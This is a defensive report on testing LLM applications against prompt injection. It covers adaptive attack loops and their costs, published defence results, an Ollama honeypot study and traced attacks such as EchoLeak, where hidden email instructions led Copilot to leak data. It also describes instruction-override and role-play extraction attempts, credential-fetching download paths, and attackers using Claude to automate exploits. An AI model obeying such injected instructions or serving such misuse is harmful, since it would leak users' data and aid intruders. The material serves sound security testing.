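The score is difficult to design. If it records only success or failure, the attacking model can't tell which failed attempt came closest, and Nasr and colleagues warn that the search becomes nearly random. They had another model grade attempts from 1 to 10. The shop could instead score attempts from its own records, giving one point if the assistant looks up the order, two if it calls the refund tool and the code refuses, and three if the fake payment company records £80.

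A graded score can also mislead. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. The shop should therefore count an attack as successful only if it reaches three points.

#### What a run costs

An adaptive run needs many more requests than a replay. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario. Where their automated search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

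Each question to the shop's assistant costs $0.00045 at the Haiku prices given earlier. If the attacking model is Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it reads 5,000 tokens of earlier attempts and writes 500 tokens for each new one, it adds $0.015 per attempt. At that rate, 800 attempts at one goal cost about $12, and a test with 40 goals would cost up to $500.

Time may be the bigger problem, because each attempt has to wait for the previous reply. At ten seconds an attempt, 800 attempts at one goal take more than two hours, and 40 goals take almost four days unless the tool works on several at once. A team could run such a test before a major release and use the nightly run for fixed probes.

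#### Reading the result

If the loop stops without a success, the tester has learned only that this attacker failed within this budget. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training models to resist prompt injection, reports tests with an existing adaptive attack. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacking model's score never rose above zero, so it had nothing to learn from, and the researchers declined to count these runs as evidence of robustness. A tester can check for the same problem by first running the loop against the application with its defences switched off. If the attack fails there too, the tester should repair the loop before drawing conclusions about the defences.

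Fifty successful attacks may reveal only one weakness. According to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), earlier adaptive attackers found only a narrow range of successful attacks. Once an attacking model finds a story that works, little pushes it to try a different one. The tester can fix that weakness and run the loop again, or reward the attacking model for attempts that differ from earlier ones.

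An adaptive run is also hard to repeat. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate is specific to one session and may not be reproducible. This is a particular problem after a repair, since the attacking model may try different attacks the second time. The team should add every successful attack to the fixed set. Replaying those attacks shows whether the repair stopped them, and a new adaptive run can show whether a different attack still works.

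### Results against published defences

In 2025 and 2026, several groups found that defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones. This was true of all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested and many of the ten tested in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). A vendor's result on a public list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how its defence would perform against an attacker who keeps trying.

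The size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the strongest attack, averaged over several defences. Switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised this rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another.

Some defences held up better. Ma and colleagues found that several defences that restrict what an AI agent may do, instead of trying to recognise malicious text, still gave some protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against attacks that tried to extract secrets. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and it let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a known secret fairly easily, so the same approach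 may work less well against problems such as bad advice. But the result fits the earlier recommendation that the shop's refund code should check who owns an order, whatever the model requests.

Ma and colleagues also found that injected instructions worked much more often when the user left the choice of action open. If a customer asks the shop's assistant to "do whatever the courier's email says" instead of naming an action, such as "refund order 1182", an attacker's instruction in the email looks like part of the task. A tester who plants instructions in content should therefore include some open requests, because testing only precise ones would make the assistant look safer than it is.

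### People against programs

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a website where people try to break LLM applications in a series of challenges. Their company, Dreadnode, runs the site. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from February 2024 to March 2025.

In the main result, each case is one user's work on one challenge. Users solved 47.6% of cases with manual attempts alone and 69.5% when they used any automation. Only 347 cases, about 5% of the total, involved automation. Users solved 76.9% of the 160 cases that were fully automated and 63.1% of the 187 that combined automation with manual attempts. Only about 2% of individual attempts worked, so persistence mattered.

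Users chose their own methods, so the comparison is less fair than it looks. A visitor who typed three prompts and left counts as a manual failure, whereas someone who wrote a program was probably more skilled or more determined. The sorting method adds to this problem because it initially labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated.

Automated sessions also included many more attempts than manual ones, although the exact number is unclear. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and eight per manual session. But at 472.5 attempts each, the 868 automated sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset.

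The difficulty of the challenges doesn't seem to explain the difference. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though some of those rates are based on only one or two automated successes.

Successful manual attackers were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated attacks. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, but their medians give a ratio of 7.7. They point out that this comparison is also biased, since few people write a program to solve a puzzle they can finish by hand in five minutes.

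The study is good evidence that automation can beat casual manual testing, but much weaker evidence that it beats an equally determined expert. Its targets were also mostly older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral.

Nasr and colleagues tested more motivated people by running a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. They compared the results with their automated search on 29 scenarios, and the search succeeded in 69% of them. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, but many people tried, while the search had only one run at each. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. On this evidence, a good automated search is roughly as effective as a capable individual, and a large group of people is more effective than either.

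A company could reasonably use an automated attacker for regular tests and occasionally pay several people to attack the application too. These testers should know which defences the application uses, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, because a real attacker may eventually find out.

### What BAS products do

Most of the BAS products described earlier appear to replay attacks or reword them in fixed ways. Maiorano's engine and Keysight's Link Trap attacks use stored text. Cymulate's software varies its prompts, but Shvarts doesn't describe it using a reply to write the next prompt. Pentera says its software adapts attacks, but it is referring to attacks on ordinary web applications.

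A company that wants to test attacks over several messages could use PyRIT alongside a BAS product.

A product described as "AI-driven" or "multi-turn" may not adapt its attacks, since an AI may have written the prompts months earlier and a script can contain several turns. To check, a buyer can ask for the complete log of an attack that failed at first and see whether the later messages respond to the application's replies.

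## How recorded attacks differ from simulated ones

Most BAS products replay stored attacks, so their results are most useful if real attackers also reuse old attacks and aim them at the same parts of an application. Incident databases and honeypots provide some evidence of whether they do. An incident database collects attacks and failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. A honeypot is a decoy server with no legitimate users that records whatever strangers try on it.

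### What the incident records contain

OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks is the first edition to take incidents into account. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI-related harms. He said the project built classifiers to process the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Those records count for a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote by practitioners counts for the rest. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgment.

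The practitioners' vote and the incident records differed most on misinformation and prompt injection. Misinformation ranked much higher in the records than in the vote. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

A simple weighted average of the two ranks would have cost prompt injection its first place. With a rank of 1 in the vote and 11 at best in the records, it would have scored

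$$0.75\times 1+0.25\times 11=3.5.$$

Invicti reports that sensitive information disclosure, which finished second, had full agreement between the vote and the records. If it ranked second in both, its average rank would be 2, which would have put it first. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, so that a large lead in the vote could make up for a poor result in the records. Either way, prompt injection came first because of practitioners' opinions, not recorded attacks.

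The records also include many misinformation incidents that probably happened without an attacker, and a BAS tool wouldn't look for those. Mend.io, a security company, uses the records to argue that the most expensive failures involve no attacker and happen when something downstream relies on a wrong answer from the model. Incident counts can't support the claim about expense, because a wrong returns deadline and a stolen customer database each count as one incident.

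In other cases the attacker uses the model as a tool. OWASP also publishes a round-up of incidents, and the edition for January 1 to April 11, 2026 covers eight, according to the website Claw Times. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and exploit writing against Mexican government agencies. Testing the agencies' own chatbots would not have shown whether their networks could withstand such an attack.

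### Why so few records involve prompt injection

OWASP attributes the low count of recorded prompt injection attacks to a "defense effect". Companies work hard to block these attacks, so few clean examples of successful ones reach a public database.

Other evidence does not fit well with OWASP's claim. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. In the tests described earlier, most applications leaked their system prompts, and adaptive attacks beat every defence that Nasr and colleagues tried. OWASP could still be right if companies limit what a manipulated model can do, because an attack that achieves nothing is unlikely to be recorded as an incident.

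Under-reporting would produce the same low count. If someone talks the shop's assistant into an £80 refund, the shop may never notice. If it does notice, it has little reason to tell anyone.

The choice of databases may matter even more. A vulnerability database describes flaws in products, and an entry usually names the affected versions and the fix, but a manipulated conversation with one shop's assistant has neither. An injection can also be filed under another heading. For example, a classifier might label an attack that leaks a customer's address as sensitive information disclosure. Misinformation is easier to record, because anyone who checks a false answer can report it.

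OWASP couldn't classify 1,075 records, and if most of them were prompt injections, adding them could lift prompt injection into the top ten. If each classified record went into one category, a category in eleventh place could hold at most an eleventh of the 6,639 classified records, or about 600. There is no direct evidence that most of the unclassified records were prompt injections, but a brief report of a manipulated conversation might lack the detail needed to classify it.

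To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes. Honeypots record attempts.

### Visitors to a decoy model server

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. Ollama doesn't require a login by default, so anyone who can reach a server over the internet can use its models. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers.

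The researchers ran four decoys for 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026. Two were on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. None had a real model behind it. At each location, one decoy gave fixed replies, while the other could also do simple sums, repeat a word on request and remember a visitor's changes for the length of a session.

The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 IP addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for information such as the software's version or a list of its models. Another 19% sent text for a model to process, and 1.4% were attempts to download, upload, create or delete models.

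These totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, or 22% of all the traffic, while the typical visitor sent two or three. One person can use many addresses, and some visitors were probably harmless, because research services such as Shodan also scan the internet for servers.

Elzer and colleagues sorted the prompts by type. These are the combined counts for the two endpoints that answer text:

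| What the prompt asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A sum | 31,703 | 56.8% |
| Nothing meaningful, such as a random string or "ping" | 7,186 | 12.9% |
| A word or number repeated back | 5,687 | 10.2% |
| Information about the model or the system it runs on | 4,148 | 7.4% |
| A reply to a greeting | 2,988 | 5.4% |
| General knowledge or creative writing | 2,008 | 3.6% |
| A string of characters reversed | 1,536 | 2.8% |
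| Anything else, including 19 requests for harmful content | 563 | 1.0% |

The senders probably used the sums, greetings and repetitions to check whether the server worked and which model it ran. In some of the requests for information, they only asked for the model's name, but in others they used role-play, orders to ignore earlier instructions, or requests for a translation to try to obtain the system prompt, passwords or file names. The published counts don't separate the innocent questions from the attacks, but even if all 4,148 requests for information were prompt injections, they would be a small part of the traffic.

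The decoys had no defences, so defences can't explain this small share. But the visitors had little to gain from prompt injection, because a bare model server has no customer orders and can't issue refunds. The shop's assistant might therefore attract quite different attacks.

Visitors to the decoys made only 19 requests for harmful content, whereas jailbreaks are the largest group of Maiorano's probes. Visitors also made 501 attempts to have the decoys download "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. Anyone who can install such a model on the server doesn't need to jailbreak the one already there.

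### Four attacks traced from entry to effect

The table below compares a demonstration by researchers with three kinds of attack that strangers attempted on the decoys. The last column shows the part of each that an ordinary chat probe would exercise.

| Attack | Evidence | Entry and steps | Intended effect | Tested by a chat probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | An email with hidden instructions reaches Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts private data into a web address | The data reaches the attacker's server | Whether the model follows such an instruction |
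| Use of someone else's cloud account | Attempts on decoys | A visitor finds an open server and requests a cloud model through it | The owner pays for the visitor's answers | Whether a stranger gets an answer |
| Download from an internal address | Attempts on decoys | A visitor tells the server to fetch a "model" from inside the owner's network | The server exposes credentials or other internal data | Nothing |
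| Altered model | Attempts on decoys | A visitor creates a model with new standing instructions | Later users receive the attacker's message | The altered reply, if the probe uses that model |

#### Hidden instructions in an email

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in 2025 and said it knew of no affected customers. The attacker sends the victim an email, and the victim doesn't have to open it or click on anything. The attack takes effect when the victim asks Copilot an ordinary question and retrieval picks up the email along with the victim's own files.

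As with the planted kettle review, a tester who types the hidden instruction into the chat would exercise only the middle of this attack.

Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect injection on their decoys, but the decoys didn't read emails or documents, so this isn't evidence that attackers avoid the method.

#### Someone else's cloud account

An Ollama server can pass requests on to models in the cloud. If the owner has connected an open server to a paid account, a visitor can use that account as if they had stolen its API key. Visitors sent the decoys 9,621 prompts that named cloud models.

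A single chat request without a login would reveal this weakness, so a simulation should find it easily if it has the server's address. Of the 17 probes, Maiorano's probe for an expensive model is the closest, but it tests whether a caller can choose the model, and the more basic failure here is that the caller has any access.

#### A download that isn't a model

In this attack, a visitor supplies an address or file path where the server expects the name of a model. A vulnerable server then fetches something the visitor couldn't reach directly, such as the credentials a cloud machine uses to identify itself. Of the 3,832 download requests visitors made, ten named internal addresses and 55 contained file paths. Some of the paths led to cloud credentials and SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to servers. The most dangerous requests were among the rarest, so a team that chose its probes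 by attack frequency would leave them out.

One visitor with a Russian internet provider tried several such attacks in a row, first requesting downloads from internal addresses, then creating models containing malicious instructions, and then trying file paths. Many of the model names included CVE numbers, the labels for publicly known flaws, although some of the numbers were unrelated to the attack or didn't exist. Eight of the names also contained what look like timestamps spanning only eight seconds, so a script almost certainly sent the requests.

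None of Maiorano's 17 LLM probes tests this. The engine's conventional agents might try similar attacks on a web form, but they would need Ollama's commands to do so here. Adding a probe for this attack should be fairly easy, since it consists of ordinary web requests.

#### A model that begs

In 27 requests, visitors tried to make a model ask its users for a Bitcoin donation. The text claimed that the senders had broken into the system. In 29 other attempts, visitors gave their own models the names of official ones, perhaps to fool later users or just to see whether the server would allow it. Some visitors also put system commands in a new model's settings, including commands to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

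A chat probe might show that a model has started to produce begging messages, but not how that happened. It is better to test whether a stranger's account can create a harmless model, preferably on a copy of the server, because the attack can't begin without that ability.

Elzer and colleagues count attempts under nine of the ten OWASP categories, all except vector and embedding weaknesses. This seems generous, because the count apparently includes misinformation, and it is hard to see how anyone could attempt that on a server with no model.

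### Where attackers enter and how long they stay

Maiorano's engine checks five paths, including `/api/chat`, which exists on an Ollama server but received only 5% of the requests for a model to process text. Almost all the other requests went to `/api/generate`, which isn't on the engine's list. The engine could test an exposed Ollama server and miss the endpoint that strangers use most.

A simulation aimed at the shop's support assistant would also not test other model servers on the shop's network. The shop rents its model, but one of its developers might have set up Ollama for an experiment and forgotten about it. An attacker scanning the whole internet could find that server without knowing that the support assistant exists.

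Strangers also keep looking for exposed servers after a simulation has finished. Over 84 days, each of the two cloud decoys received requests from about 1,400 addresses, or about 17 new ones a day. If a developer accidentally exposed a model server on a Monday, someone would probably find it before a test the following weekend. Addresses that sent repeated requests typically sent them all within about a week, although a few continued for almost the whole period.

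Most of these visitors repeated the same few checks, unlike the adaptive attackers described earlier. The decoys may partly explain this, because an attacker who expected a real model might have left after getting a scripted answer. Typical visitors sent slightly more follow-up requests to the decoys with more flexible replies (a median of three, compared with two).

### Linking steps and learning about the business

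Maiorano's engine reports an exposed tool list as a finding, but an attacker can use the list to plan further steps. They might learn the refund tool's name from the list, find the £50 limit by asking about returns, and then falsely claim that a colleague has already approved an £80 refund. A tool that runs each probe separately can report the exposed list and the disclosed limit as two minor problems without testing whether the application would issue the £80 refund.

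Conventional BAS links the steps of an attack, but the LLM products described earlier mostly appear to test single prompts or short scripted conversations. Such tests may miss an attack like EchoLeak, in which data could leak even if the email system, retrieval, the model and the browser each behaved as designed.

A determined attacker's other advantage is knowledge of the business. Anyone can buy a kettle from the shop, read its returns policy and see how its staff write emails, but a stock probe contains none of this information. Several visitors to the decoys asked for company names, project names and hostnames, which suggests that they wanted such details, though the decoys contained none.

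A tester can know even more than an attacker. The shop can give its testers the system prompt, the refund rules and the names of the tools, so they can write probes that a stranger would need weeks to develop. A company that runs only its vendor's scenarios loses this advantage.

### What replayed attacks can catch

Defenders of simulation can reply that it is meant to catch known weaknesses, including repaired ones that have come back, and that most attackers reuse old methods. The honeypot data support the claim about reuse. Apart from sums and reversed strings, which varied only in their numbers and letters, the main endpoint received about 19,800 prompts, of which only 173 were distinct. The 4,148 requests for information about the model or system used just 72 wordings, all of which a fixed set of probes could include.

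Old software flaws also remained popular. Visitors tried a file-path flaw in Ollama that has had a public CVE number since 2024. A tool that replays this attack every night would warn a company that had accidentally restored an old version.

Some of the visitors may have been running simulations. Well over half of the download requests used model names that suggest a test, such as the name of a model that doesn't exist. Most of the downloads from outside addresses pointed to a public service that security testers use to check whether a server has made contact. The traffic a decoy receives can look the same whether it comes from a careful tester or a criminal in the first stage of an attack.

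The reply is weaker for targeted attacks. A honeypot with no business behind it attracts people who scan for any open server, so it records a lot of repetition. Someone who wanted to attack a particular business would not have visited it. Such an attacker might send a single new message, which would not visibly change the counts above even if it did more damage than all the rest.

Attackers also start trying new flaws quickly. The internal-address attack uses a flaw with a 2026 CVE number, and visitors tried it before the study ended in September. A vendor that updates its scenarios once a year would have added this attack too late.

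Elzer and colleagues have released their data, with the IP addresses disguised, so a company that runs its own models can replay the recorded requests as probes against a copy of its server. It would have to remove the harmful commands first. A company like the shop would learn more by rebuilding each step of a case such as EchoLeak with harmless content, starting with the email or product review that lets the attacker in.
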